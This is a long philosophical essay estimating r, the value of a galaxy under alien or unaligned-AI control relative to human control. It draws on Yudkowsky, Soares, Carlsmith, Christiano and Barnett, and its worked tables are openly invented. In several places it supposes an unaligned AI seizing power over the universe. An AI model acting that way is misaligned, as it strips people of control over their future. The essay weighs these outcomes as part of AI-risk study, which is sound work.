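How low r falls depends on how much is lost when values differ a little. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile, so that a future that doesn't inherit its goals in detail from human morality will contain almost nothing of worth, and losing even one part of human value can be enough to ruin it. Carlsmith discusses three of his examples. If a powerful agent shared every human value except avoiding boredom, it might replay a single perfect experience forever. If the missing value were contact with reality, the agent might put everyone in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. If it were consciousness, the agent might build a busy and prosperous civilization in which nobody felt anything.

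Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, objects that these are rather special ways of being slightly different. Removing consciousness from human values is a small edit to a list but not a small change. A more general argument for fragility relies on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it directly. Among ordinary schools, pupils with higher marks have usually learned more. But someone who could do anything at all to raise marks would replace the pupils with machines that print correct answers. The argument generalises this case:

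- Two standards can agree closely across the options that people normally face.
- A very powerful agent searches a much larger range of options, and picks the one that scores highest on its own standard.
- In that larger range the two standards no longer go together, so a top score on one is no evidence of a good score on the other.
- The result is therefore likely to be about as good, by the other standard, as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing.

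The argument depends mostly on the claim that the standards diverge, and Carlsmith notes that somebody still needs to explain when and why this happens. Marks and learning diverge because it is possible to have one without the other. But if an alien species valued friendship and knowledge for their own sakes, and merely wanted slightly more knowledge than humans do, searching harder would give it more of both.

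Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, defend a version of the fragility claim that doesn't depend on a runaway machine. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are happy and free, war has ended, and hardly any animals suffer. They argue that a single flaw could still make it miss most of the achievable value. It might stay small when a bigger civilization would have been billions of times better, or it might allow people to own digital minds. It might also fill its machines with bliss when achievement mattered instead, or the reverse. They suggest treating the value of a future as the product of many factors, so that a very low score on one greatly reduces the total.

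An invented example shows how much depends on whether the factors multiply. Suppose that ten features make a galaxy good, and that humans have a 90% chance of securing each one, independently of the rest. The last two columns give r for aliens with various chances of securing each feature:

| Aliens' chance for each feature | r if each feature adds a tenth of the value | r if all ten are necessary for any value |
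|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.003 |

Fragility magnifies any difference between humans and aliens, but it doesn't lower r on its own. If both are equally likely to get each feature right, r is 1 however fragile value is, because both galaxies will probably be disappointing. The example also assumes that the features are independent. If social species tended to acquire friendship, curiosity and play together, the aliens would do better than in the last column.

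The fragility thesis therefore predicts a large loss for civilizations that evolved separately, unless evolution tends to produce similar values. Soares thinks it does to some extent. He expects more overlap between humans and aliens than between humans and an unaligned AI, since natural selection shaped both species, and he notes that even ant-queens might care about their young in ways that faintly resemble human love. But he sees no reason why a randomly chosen species should share humans' complicated values, and his rough probabilities reflect much less value under alien control than under human control. He adds that overlap could make things worse, because aliens who care about consciousness can create torment as well as joy, whereas a civilization indifferent to it would probably create little of either.

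There is good reason to doubt that value is this fragile. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by the gambles a person should accept. On their view, we should turn down many futures that seem wonderful, even if they were guaranteed, for a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. Most people would surely take the wonderful future, and anyone who would still take it after reflection has values that are not fragile in this sense. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that such easygoing views are surprisingly hard to spell out plausibly.

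### Carlsmith's challenge

Carlsmith worries in *An even deeper atheism* that the futures different people would choose might be as bad as paperclips by one another's values. The argument that value is fragile sets no minimum size for a difference in values that would ruin a future, so it also applies to differences between humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a happy life inside an illusion. If Yudkowsky is right that such futures are worthless, and the friends would still want them after reflection, then the friends are in effect paperclip maximizers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

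Even people who agree on a moral theory could disagree about which futures are valuable. Two hedonists might both want to fill the universe with the best possible pleasure but define it slightly differently. If a small change in the definition removes most of the value, each would regard the other's universe as almost worthless. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to San Francisco train lines that share a track for several stops and end up in different cities. Utilitarians and religious believers both give to charity, but Alexander suggests that with unlimited power, utilitarians might fill the universe with drugged rats, while believers might spend eternity singing hymns inside giant jewelled cubes.

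Soares has predicted that the first powerful AIs will be a tangle of parts, and that their final goals will depend on how they happen to resolve their internal conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that failed predictions correct an agent's false beliefs but not its bad values, because strange goals don't make its predictions wrong. Carlsmith points out that both claims also apply to humans. Humans start from more similar places than humans and AIs do, but he asks how similar they need to be.

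If pushed far enough, this reasoning leads to the "deeper atheism" of the essay's title, a refusal to trust anyone but oneself with great power. Pushed further, it rules out trusting even one's future self. Reading a book or falling in love might change a person's values slightly, so she would have to become dictator of the universe immediately. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks that some assumptions behind the usual case for AI risk lead towards it, and that anyone who wants to stop short of it has to explain how.

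### Ways of stopping earlier

Humans' values might converge if they reflected. With better information and more time, the friends who like illusions might come to care about contact with reality, or Yudkowsky might stop caring about it. Carlsmith calls such convergence a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. People share genes, bodies and much of their upbringing, which makes some convergence likely but doesn't show that there would be enough to overcome an argument that allows for no error.

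Another reply appeals to saturation. Once people have every comfort they want for themselves and their families, they might spend the rest of an enormous fortune on wider concerns, where they disagree less. *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia* from the research organisation Forethought, gives this argument some weight but also offers evidence against it. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. Some selfish wants also never run out. A person might want a million years of bliss, a thousand copies of himself, or more galaxies than his rival. Carlsmith also asks why we shouldn't build AIs with easily satisfied values, if such values are possible.

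A simpler reply is to deny that value is so fragile. Carlsmith's view that many people would do far better than paperclips seems plainly right. Most people would be unhappy to live in a universe designed around their neighbours' idea of perfection, but they would still think it better than an empty one. But if differences in values between humans do little damage, a difference in values alone doesn't show that aliens or AIs would ruin a galaxy. Anyone defending a low r has to say which differences matter and show that aliens or AIs have them.

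A reader of Carlsmith's essay argues that if every additional powerful agent with different values made things worse for those already here, population growth would be bad for us, since each newborn has its own values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet few people would be better off, even selfishly, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The reader allows that the comparison fails if the newcomers are warlike or band together against humans. The argument also assumes that we live alongside the newcomers, who may invent medicines and write songs for us, so it gives no reassurance about a distant galaxy from which we receive nothing.

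Carlsmith himself suggests looking at the balance of power. People have never had identical goals. They live together peacefully because they are constrained by laws, rivals and limited means, so nobody learns what their neighbours would do with absolute power. Much of the horror in stories about AI comes from imagining one agent with complete control, and a human in that position would be frightening too. But he doesn't think dividing power is enough. A galaxy split between an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples would have a balance of power but contain little of value, so people who care about joy or love need some power of their own.

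People with minority values who control some resources may be able to trade for more of what they want. Forethought's essay describes a future in which most people want a comfortable common-sense utopia and a minority want as much welfare as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups can also share the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

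By your reflective values, trade adds more to the value of human control than to the value of alien control. If humans hold a galaxy, some of them probably share those values, at least roughly, and can bargain for them. But if aliens took everything, there might be nobody left with your values to bargain with them.

### Whether aliens would reach the same truths

Soares assumes that values come from the minds that have them. Moral realists deny this and think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone feels, much as 7 is prime whether or not anyone can count. Soares's observation that a value must be in us to move us doesn't refute moral realism. Our grasp of prime numbers is in our brains too, but the numbers don't depend on our brains, and aliens who study arithmetic will find the same ones.

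If moral realism is true, aliens who thought long enough might discover the same moral truths humans would, and then use a galaxy equally well. They might do better if humans had gone wrong. If value instead depends on the valuer, a human judge has a reason to favour human control, because other humans are more likely than aliens to end up with values like the judge's own.

Forethought's essay offers a way to ask the question without settling what morality is. Would beings from very different starting points, including aliens and AIs, arrive at the same ethical views under good conditions for reflection, or would only beings that start close together, such as humans, do so? And would we, on reflection, endorse the views they arrived at?

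Some philosophers take human history as evidence of objective moral truth. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan 2019) challenges one such argument, by Michael Smith. Smith observes that moral debate has tended to bring people's views together. He infers that informed and rational people would resolve their remaining disagreements, and thinks the best explanation is that there are moral facts to discover. *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (Arvan 2021) discusses a similar dispute. Michael Huemer takes the spread of liberal values across cultures as evidence of objective moral progress, but Nathan Cofnas thinks it is better explained by processes that don't track moral truth, such as self-interest. Arvan identifies a gap in Cofnas's explanation.

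Whoever is right about the past, human history is weak evidence about whether aliens would share our ethics. All human societies belong to one species, and most have traded with, copied or conquered one another. In 1890, for example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy after heavy pressure from the United States government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but their disapproval is weak evidence about whether it is wrong. Two civilizations that had never been in contact would provide a much better test, because they would have reached any detailed agreement about ethics independently.

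Forethought's essay also warns against treating present agreement as strong evidence that people would agree after reflection. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing about what to use them for. Humanity has also done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now may diverge with more of it, just as people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

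A galaxy under alien control would be as good as a human judge could hope only if reflection led both species to the same detailed answers. The aliens would have to do that reflection, rather than just ask clever machines how to get more of what they already wanted. They would also have to be willing and able to act on what they learned. They might be unable to if their founders had already fixed the civilization's course permanently, or if competition between its members left nobody free to choose.

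Realism makes agreement more likely but doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. On some accounts, anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong must have some motive to avoid it. People who suspect the truth will be demanding might then prefer not to learn it, as some avoid lectures on how much they should give to charity. On other accounts, a person can accept a moral truth and remain unmoved. Either way, if the correct morality is very strange, what it requires may be very different from what anyone, human or alien, wants to do.

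If there are no such truths, the gap closes but agreement becomes harder to explain. In an example from Forethought's essay, two people who both become classical utilitarians still have to agree on what pleasure is, which of countless possible experiences is best, and what kind of brain produces it most efficiently. The essay calls these open questions free parameters, meaning that reason and consistency leave them undecided. The method of reflection has its own free parameters, such as how much weight to give a simple theory when it conflicts with a strong intuition. Shared human instincts might settle some of these questions, but hardly all of them.

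These possibilities affect r in an unexpected way. Suppose Gita thinks a galaxy is worth 100 if whoever controls it shares her reflective values and 1 if they don't. Suppose also that one randomly chosen member of the controlling species will decide how to use it.

| Who would share Gita's values after reflection | Human control | Alien control | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humans and all aliens | 100 | 100 | 1 |
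| All humans but no aliens | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| One human in 1,000 and no aliens | 1.1 | 1 | 0.91 |

Human control has the greatest advantage when humans would agree with one another on reflection but aliens wouldn't agree with them. If reflection would instead lead everyone to different values, human control would be little better than alien control by Gita's values, and r would rise towards 1 because its baseline, the value of human control, would be much lower. Trade could restore the advantage. If the few humans who shared her values could bargain for half of what she wanted, human control would be worth about 50, and r would fall to 0.02.

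MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After working through arguments about convergence and trade, he now puts it at 5% to 10%. On that estimate, human control would still be far from ideal, so aliens could do much better if they are good at discovering and acting on moral truths.

### Being nicer than Clippy

Someone who assigns a low r to other agents' control must still decide how to treat those agents. Carlsmith takes up this question in *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer). He worries that people who compare agents only by what they would do with spare galaxies will come to see humans and Clippy as basically alike, except that Clippy wants paperclips and humans want fun. On that view, anyone strong enough would clear away all existing creatures and use their atoms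 for something better. A strict utilitarian with enough power would seem to have the same reason to do this as Clippy does.

Yudkowsky once asked the interviewer Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer built by extremely slow aliens, whose society included something like factory farming. Fridman could probably escape and take over their world. Yudkowsky assumed that Fridman was too nice to slaughter them all on the way out, and Fridman eventually agreed. Carlsmith thinks that part of being nice is giving other agents' preferences some weight in their own right. On this view, the aliens' desire not to die is a reason not to kill them, even if nobody would miss their society.

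In his view, niceness gives preferences some weight, but other values can outweigh it. He doesn't claim that satisfying preferences is all that matters, which would require people to help sadists enjoy themselves and to treat paperclips as a worthy cause whenever somebody wanted them enough.

Carlsmith's main example is a group of humans who like paperclips. They are kind, law-abiding and cooperative, and in their spare time they fill their garages and gardens with neat boxes of paperclips. Their neighbours may find this a sad waste of a garden, but hardly anyone would think it justified breaking in to plant roses. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preference" for a wish to control what others do with what is properly theirs. Liberal societies ask people to restrain such wishes, which allows people with different hobbies, religions and tastes to live side by side.

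This tolerance has limits. Nobody may torture a child, even in the privacy of their own home, and Carlsmith would extend the same protection to digital minds on a home computer. He also accepts that outsiders may sometimes cross a border to stop atrocities. That would justify helping the Fuzzies, because the ant-people mean to kill them. It wouldn't justify conquering a planet of paperclip makers who hurt nobody, even if a visitor saw little value in paperclips. Harder cases remain, such as whether a government may tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor staple lovers.

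Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip lovers work harder and cooperate better than everyone else. They break no laws and make everybody richer. Within a few decades they will be the most powerful group on Earth, and they will eventually use most of the universe for paperclips, while leaving everyone else secure and with ample space. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a different sort of bad outcome from one in which they murdered everybody. People may use force against murderers that they may not use against competitors, and a race to settle empty galaxies is a form of competition.

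Someone can therefore set r at 0.001 for the paperclip lovers and still think it wrong to attack them. She may try to reach the empty galaxies first, persuade the paperclip lovers to pursue something else, or defend herself if they invade.

For the same reason, Carlsmith doubts that coherent extrapolated volition should include only humans. If people already shared the world with intelligent AIs that were moral patients, and someone was about to decide the future for everyone, excluding the AIs because they aren't human would be speciesism. If having different values justified excluding them, it would justify excluding many humans too. He is even open to respecting sophisticated agents that may not be sentient, since he doubts that current ideas of consciousness are clear enough to decide who deserves respect. Including them might make the outcome worse by human standards, as fairness sometimes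 does.

It is uncertain whether niceness would survive reflection. In an online debate with Soares about kindness, one participant expected to conclude eventually that existing minds deserve no special consideration over better ones that could replace them. Christiano disagreed, and doubted that humanity would give up almost all of its kindness towards existing creatures, however long it thought. If he is wrong, judging by reflective values could lead to the same disregard for existing creatures that makes Clippy frightening.

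Respect for boundaries isn't enough for a good future. The citizens of a galaxy could all keep the peace, honour contracts and leave their neighbours alone even if love, joy and consciousness itself had disappeared. Carlsmith concludes that people who care about those things will have to do more than tolerate others, and will need enough power to keep those things in existence.

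## Estimating what a galaxy under foreign control is worth

Nobody has seen a galaxy under anyone's control, so every figure for r is a judgement and not a measurement. Breaking the judgement into parts makes it easier to see which of them matter most. Four facts about a foreign civilization largely determine how good its galaxy would be:

- whether its members, or the minds they create, can feel anything
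- how far their aims overlap with what is valuable
- how much of the best achievable value they realize
- how often they cause suffering.

People who disagree about morality can all use this list, though they will fill it in differently. A hedonist will ask whether the aliens care about pleasure. Someone who judges by reflective values will ask whether the aliens aim at roughly what she would want after long thought.

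### A worked example

In this invented example, a galaxy can turn out in four ways. "Empty" means the galaxy contains nothing of value, even if it is full of machines.

| Outcome | Value | Probability under foreign control | Probability under own control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Modestly good | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Empty | 0 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Harmful | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

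Multiplying each value by its probability and adding up the results gives:

- Foreign control: 0.05 + 0.03 + 0 − 0.01 = 0.07
- Own control: 0.30 + 0.05 + 0 − 0.01 = 0.34
- r = 0.07 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.21

So five foreign galaxies would be worth about as much as one human galaxy.

Suppose that the foreign galaxy has a 40% chance of containing anyone who can feel, and that a galaxy without feeling is worth nothing. The "empty" row therefore has a probability of 0.60. How the other 0.40 divides between excellent and modest outcomes depends on the overlap in aims, and the 0.05 for harm reflects how likely the controllers are to cause suffering. The second column shows how much good the controllers get out of the galaxy in each case.

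If we learned that sentient minds lived there, the expected value of foreign control would rise to 0.07 ÷ 0.40 = 0.175, and r would rise to about 0.51. Doubt about sentience therefore reduces the expected value of foreign control by more than half.

The ratio r also depends on moral weights. Someone who gives foreign welfare half the weight of human welfare gets an r of about 0.10. Someone who thinks harm is ten times as important as the table implies has to change both values in the ratio, because humans can also cause harm. Foreign control is then worth 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02 and own control 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, so r is about −0.08. Foreign control is worth zero when harm counts eight times as much as in the table. At 35 times, own control is worth zero, and r is no longer useful.

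The value of a modestly good galaxy affects r less than we might expect, because modest outcomes are common on both sides. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increases r only to about 0.35, and lowering it to 0.01 reduces r to about 0.15.

The value assumed for human control has a larger effect on r. In the example, human control is worth 0.34 of an excellent outcome, but MacAskill expects a surviving humanity to achieve only 5% to 10% of what it could. If human control were worth only that much and foreign control were still worth 0.07, r would be between 0.7 and 1.4.

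### Sentience in aliens and machines

Soares doubts that most advanced aliens can feel anything. He thinks human consciousness is a fairly accidental result of our evolutionary history, and that a species could develop science and spacecraft without it. To show that competence doesn't require feeling, he imagines a time machine that takes random actions and resets time unless the universe ends up full of paperclips. In the only history that survives, factories would appear, defend themselves and spread across the stars in what would look like a brilliant plan, even though nothing had planned it.

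The time machine example shows that powerful behaviour without feeling is conceivable, but not how common it is. Nobody can build such a machine, and aliens will have evolved brains or something with the same function.

Soares also thinks that people see minds too readily, as when they see faces in clouds or sympathize with stick figures in comic strips. Suppose everyone silently said "I sneezed" after sneezing, and that this remark was what mattered morally. A dog's sneeze would be poor evidence that the dog made the remark, because the remark isn't needed to explain why dogs sneeze. Similarly, an alien that pulls its limb out of a fire may do so for the same evolutionary reason as a human, but lack whatever further process makes the human's burn hurt.

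In 2022 Soares put the odds that many, rather than few, advanced alien species are sentient at 1 to 2 or 1 to 3. These odds assume that his picture of consciousness contains no huge mistakes, and he thought there was about a one-in-four chance that it does. If we treat the question as a coin toss in that case, the overall probability that many are sentient is between 31% and 38%. He said he had only fragments of a theory of consciousness and did not set them out, so readers can't check the basis for the odds.

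The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober defend the opposite starting point. Their argument is Copernican, meaning that it warns against assuming that we occupy a special place in the universe:

- The universe probably contains many species whose behaviour is as sophisticated as ours.
- If only humans, or only a small minority of these species, were conscious, we would be remarkably lucky.
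- Without evidence of such luck, we should assume that sophisticated aliens are conscious too.

One objection is that only a conscious being can really wonder why it is conscious. Even if only one species in a thousand were conscious, every being that really wondered this would belong to a conscious species. Our own consciousness may therefore tell us little about how common consciousness is. But the argument still seems to give the better default. Soares needs a reason to think that something unusual happened on Earth, and the reason he offers is a theory he hasn't published.

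Octopuses provide some further evidence that aliens might be conscious. Barnett points out that their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If octopuses are conscious, as many people believe, consciousness has probably evolved more than once. But octopuses and humans both evolved on Earth and both rely on neurons, and aliens might rely on something else.

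Schwitzgebel and Pober don't extend their default to machines designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness. When a stranger says her tooth hurts, the best explanation is usually that it does, but when a chatbot says something similar, its training on human complaints explains the words just as well. The chatbot might still be conscious, but its talk of pain is not good evidence that it is.

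Barnett has different reasons for expecting machines to be conscious. Leading theories of consciousness describe kinds of information processing that a computer could carry out. On global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized systems at once. Barnett adds that robots will face some of the same pressures as animals, because they too will have to cope with a physical world.

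One critic replied that animals have to learn and act with the same brain, and that pleasure and pain may have evolved to solve that problem. Engineers can separate learning from acting. In the usual training method, a procedure outside the network measures its error and adjusts its connections. The network never receives the error as an input, so it is hard to see how it could feel the error as punishment. The critic gave perhaps a 20% chance that something like this explanation is right, but said the number was made up.

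Soares is far more doubtful about machines than about aliens. He thinks that if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, there is a 90% chance that fewer than 1 in 100 would be conscious. He expects almost none to be conscious, rather than a few in every batch, but thinks he could be wrong about all of them at once.

The estimate should therefore use separate probabilities of sentience for aliens and AIs. In the invented example, r is about 0.18 if the chance of sentience is 35%, and about 0.46 if it is 90%. But if harm counts ten times as much, raising the chance from 35% to 90% lowers r from about −0.07 to about −0.18, because sentient minds can suffer as well as be happy.

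An AI that felt nothing might still build conscious minds as workers, or preserve some animals to study. Christiano doubts that such side effects would add much good. If an AI wanted certain objects to exist and they happened to be conscious, he wouldn't expect much valuable experience from them, because nobody would be trying to make their lives go well.

### How foreign aims might resemble ours

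Whether sentient aliens would use a galaxy well depends partly on whether they would care about anyone else. Soares traces the wide range of human kindness to three conditions that may not often occur together. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families, so they benefited from caring about them. They were not clever enough to calculate the exact advantage of each favour, so they evolved a general tendency to be kind. And they became powerful too quickly for evolution to narrow this tendency. A species that could calculate those advantages, or one that spent ten million years in its Stone Age, might care only about relatives and useful allies.

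Soares tentatively guesses that many aliens would trade with humans grudgingly and kill them if humans were weak, while a smaller number would be friendly. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* says Yudkowsky holds a similar view, and that he gives aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being nice, and systems produced by machine learning a chance close to zero, because human kindness depended on so many accidents.

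That 5% comes from a commenter's reading of someone else's argument, and it isn't an estimate of r. In that discussion, niceness means caring at least a little about weaker agents getting what they want. A species could be nice in this sense and still cover its galaxy with monuments. Another could have no interest in strangers but fill its galaxy with its own happy children, which would make the galaxy very good on the impartial view.

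Soares expects AIs to resemble us less than aliens would because of how engineers make them. Evolution favours creatures that survive and leave descendants, often in societies, and the instructions for building them must fit in a small set of genes. Engineers reward AIs for doing well at tasks they hope require intelligence. Soares thinks the goals that result from this training are less likely to include anything like love for one's young. He also doubts that engineers could fix this by putting AIs in a closed environment and rewarding them for reproducing, since the AIs and their environment would still differ from biology in too many ways.

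He gives little weight to the fact that AIs, unlike aliens, learn from human writing. That writing gives an AI detailed knowledge of human aims, and Barnett expects AIs to adopt some of them. But an AI can understand a value without holding it, as the customer support machine did. An AI might therefore have our concepts but not our motives, while aliens might share some of those motives even if they lack the concepts. It isn't obvious which would be better for a galaxy, though the motives seem more important.

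Another approach avoids guessing about alien psychology. If we know nothing about how being human affects how well a civilization uses its resources, we should expect humanity to do about as well as the average civilization, which makes r about 1. This is a common argument for the hypothesis that space-faring civilizations produce similar amounts of value. Supporters of the hypothesis add that spreading through space may require cooperation, curiosity and patience, so only similar species would manage it.

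But we do know that humans are sentient, that some of them want to fill the universe with happy minds, and that they run factory farms. This evidence should move our estimate of r away from 1, though it isn't clear how far. Someone who judges by her own reflective values also can't use the argument from ignorance, because she has reason to expect other humans to share those values more often than aliens do, as Gita's table showed.

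### Soares's outcome classes

Soares's 2022 judgements are the most detailed published. He sorted possible futures into seven classes and estimated how likely each would be depending on who was in control. The definitions below are shortened from his.

In one of his scenarios, humans never build superintelligent AI. He gives humans a 20% chance of keeping control of their part of the universe in that case, evolved aliens a 50% chance of taking it, and an unaligned AI built by aliens a 30% chance. He also gives one distribution over the seven classes for the case where humans keep control and another for the whole scenario. Subtracting the human share from the whole leaves a rough distribution for the foreign controllers, shown in the last column.

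| Class | Definition | Humans keep control | Aliens or alien-built AI take control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 14% | under 1% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as glorious human civilizations everywhere | 68% | 2% |
| Pretty good | Less than that, but at least as good as a universe full of fairly happy people of 2022 | 3% | 26% |
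| Conscious "meh" | Worse than that but no worse than empty, with much conscious experience | 7% | 17% |
| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 51% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than empty | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | about 0 | about 0 |

Soares called his numbers rough and unstable, and Rob Bensinger, who helped him write the essay, rounded the ones used to calculate the last column. That column also combines evolved aliens with alien-built AIs, and Soares expects much less from the AIs. Even so, the column shows that he expects many foreign galaxies to be mildly good or worthless, and few to be terrible.

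The human column covers only futures in which people never get help from superintelligence, so it isn't a forecast for own control either. Soares expects that people would achieve far more with a superintelligent AI that did what they ideally wanted. He ranks aligned superintelligence first, unaided humans second, a randomly chosen alien species third and unaligned AI last, with a large drop in value at each step. His ranking implies that r is low for aliens and lower still for unaligned AI.

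The table doesn't give an exact figure for r, because a class such as "pretty good" covers a huge range of value. A 26% chance of a pretty good galaxy adds 0.026 to the value of foreign control if such a galaxy is worth a tenth of the best possible one, but only 0.00026 if it is worth a thousandth. Soares thinks that giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse, so he probably places a universe full of contented people from 2022 near the low end of that range.

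His low ranking of aliens also depends on more than sentience. He thinks the most common kind of alien may be one that, like his crystals, feels nothing but does something interesting with its galaxy, and that humanity, on reflection, might value such a galaxy. A hedonist who accepted his odds on sentience would have to assign these galaxies no value, because nothing in them feels.

### Christiano's 25% and a later guess

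Four years earlier, Christiano had asked whether an AI might do something good with the universe even if it wasn't trying to do what humans wanted. Building an AI of that kind could be a fallback if alignment proved too difficult. He guessed that this possibility would recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by building unaligned AI, but said more thought might lower the figure to 0% or raise it above 90%.

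Christiano's 25% is a share of the value lost by building an unaligned AI instead of an aligned one. Suppose that aligned AI is worth 1 and an ordinary unaligned AI is worth 0.2. The loss is then 0.8, and recovering a quarter of it would bring the total to 0.4. The total would be 0.25 only if an ordinary unaligned AI were worth nothing, so anyone who quotes Christiano as valuing unaligned AI at a quarter of aligned AI is adding that assumption.

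His definition of a good successor does imply a figure for r. An AI qualifies if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction leaves the galaxy empty, the gamble is worth 0.9 times as much as aligned AI, so a good successor must have an r of at least 0.9. This standard is demanding, since an AI that achieved half as much as humanity would fail it even though its galaxy might contain trillions of happy lives.

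Christiano thought a civilization like those in his imagined shuffle would be particularly likely to pass, and he doubted that small changes would spoil it. He couldn't see, for example, why the life that evolved in a simulation should be any worse if the planets there were 10% smaller than real ones. This is a mild argument against the view that value is fragile, though it concerns changes in a species' surroundings rather than its goals.

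In a 2024 online discussion of the same question, one participant guessed both sides of the ratio, judging by his own idealized values and setting trade aside. He thought human control would keep about two-thirds of the value of controlling everything himself, and AI control about a ninth. He said his confidence in these numbers was extremely low. They give an r of 1/9 ÷ 2/3, or about 0.17.

His figure for AI applies only to systems that succeed in seizing power. It may therefore leave out milder unaligned AIs, which might use a galaxy better but might never acquire one. An AI that has seized power has shown that its makers failed to give it values that would have stopped it, and this should lower our opinion of its other values.

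### Barnett's case for similar value

In a 2024 essay, Barnett challenges these low figures from the standpoint of total utilitarianism. He argues that there are considerations on both sides, and that making AIs share human preferences could be roughly neutral for total welfare. He doesn't claim that unaligned AI would definitely do as well as humanity.

Barnett sees little reason to expect that alignment would increase total welfare by making AIs more likely to be conscious, since people would probably build aligned and unaligned AIs in similar ways. An AI with a pointless goal could also still have feelings. He considers a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch no more worthy than an AI's desire to make a paperclip, but if achieving the goal brings conscious satisfaction, a utilitarian should count it in both cases.

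Alignment might also help because some humans want to create more happy beings, and AIs that shared human preferences would want this too. Barnett replies that few people are total utilitarians, and that most new conscious creatures are bred for food. People are also having fewer children in much of the world. Many would rather leave wild land alone than cover it with data centres, even if those data centres housed happy minds. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. An economy serving a few billion very rich humans might contain less welfare than one with a far larger population of modestly satisfied AIs.

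A critic who works on AI safety thought this focused on the wrong source of value. He expected nearly all the good in the future to come from people who deliberately try to create it, and hardly any to be a by-product of making and buying things. A computer designed to run wonderful lives could contain far more welfare than one of the same size designed to run a factory. He added that selfishness would reduce the value of human and AI control about equally, so the comparison depends mostly on the altruists in each group.

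Barnett answered that happiness doesn't count for less because somebody wanted it for selfish reasons. If an AI gives itself an extremely intense pleasure, a utilitarian should value it as much as the same pleasure in a mind created out of kindness. The critic agreed that selfish pleasure counts, but doubted that there would be enough selfish minds to matter. There is a limit to how much ten billion humans can enjoy themselves, while somebody who wants more happiness to exist has a reason to keep making new minds until the galaxy is full.

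A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose that ordinary consumption produces 1 unit of welfare per unit of resources, that humans devote 5% of their resources to deliberately creating good lives, and that AIs devote none.

| Welfare per unit of resources spent deliberately | Human control | AI control | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.95 |
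| 100 | 5.95 | 1 | 0.17 |

If deliberate spending is only slightly more productive than ordinary consumption, Barnett is right that human control has little advantage. If it is a hundred times as productive, a small minority of altruists provides most of the value of a human galaxy. AIs could make up the difference by having altruists of their own. If they also devoted 5% to creating good lives, r would be 1 in every row. But they would have to agree with the judge about which lives are good, and the critic thought that disagreeing about which experiences are best could easily eliminate 99% of the value.

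Another critic asked why any AIs would be altruists. He thought that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and he saw no particular reason to expect empathy in an unaligned AI. Barnett replied that utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, to be more common among autistic people, who are often described as having less of the empathy that involves sharing other people's feelings. But almost all humans have some of that empathy, so comparing humans gives little evidence about a mind that has none.

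The same critic tested Barnett's arguments by reversing them. AIs might lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, such as a fondness for untouched nature, but they might equally lack the intuitions that support it. They might care more about reproducing than humans do, or less. He thought the reversed arguments were at least as convincing as the originals.

Barnett also argued that AIs could hold more welfare in the same amount of matter, because engineers can make computers very small and efficient. That may be true, but people in control of a galaxy could build the same computers and fill them with minds they had chosen, so this efficiency would raise r only if humans refused to use the technology.

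These replies show that uncertainty about AI preferences doesn't make human and AI control equally good in expectation, because we already know that some people would use a galaxy to create happy lives and don't know whether any unaligned AI would. They don't show that r is low. The critics also rely on guesses about minds that nobody has built, and their case for human control depends on a generous minority surviving, reflecting and keeping some of the wealth.

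### Suffering under foreign control

A foreign galaxy could be worse than an empty one even if nobody in it were cruel. Pain probably evolved because it was a simple and effective way to make animals protect their bodies. An AI that needed billions of workers might build them to feel pain for the same reason, and if it had no concern for others, their misery wouldn't matter to it. Humans have sometimes treated workers and animals this way too, but some people object and occasionally get laws passed against it.

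How much suffering this would cause depends on what suffering requires. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI could create enormous numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, such accidents might be rare. Engineers could also find better ways than pain to control their machines, since a worker that understands what fire would do to it can move away without first being burned. One commenter on Barnett's essay agreed that clever minds may have little use for pain, but thought fear and stress could remain useful to them.

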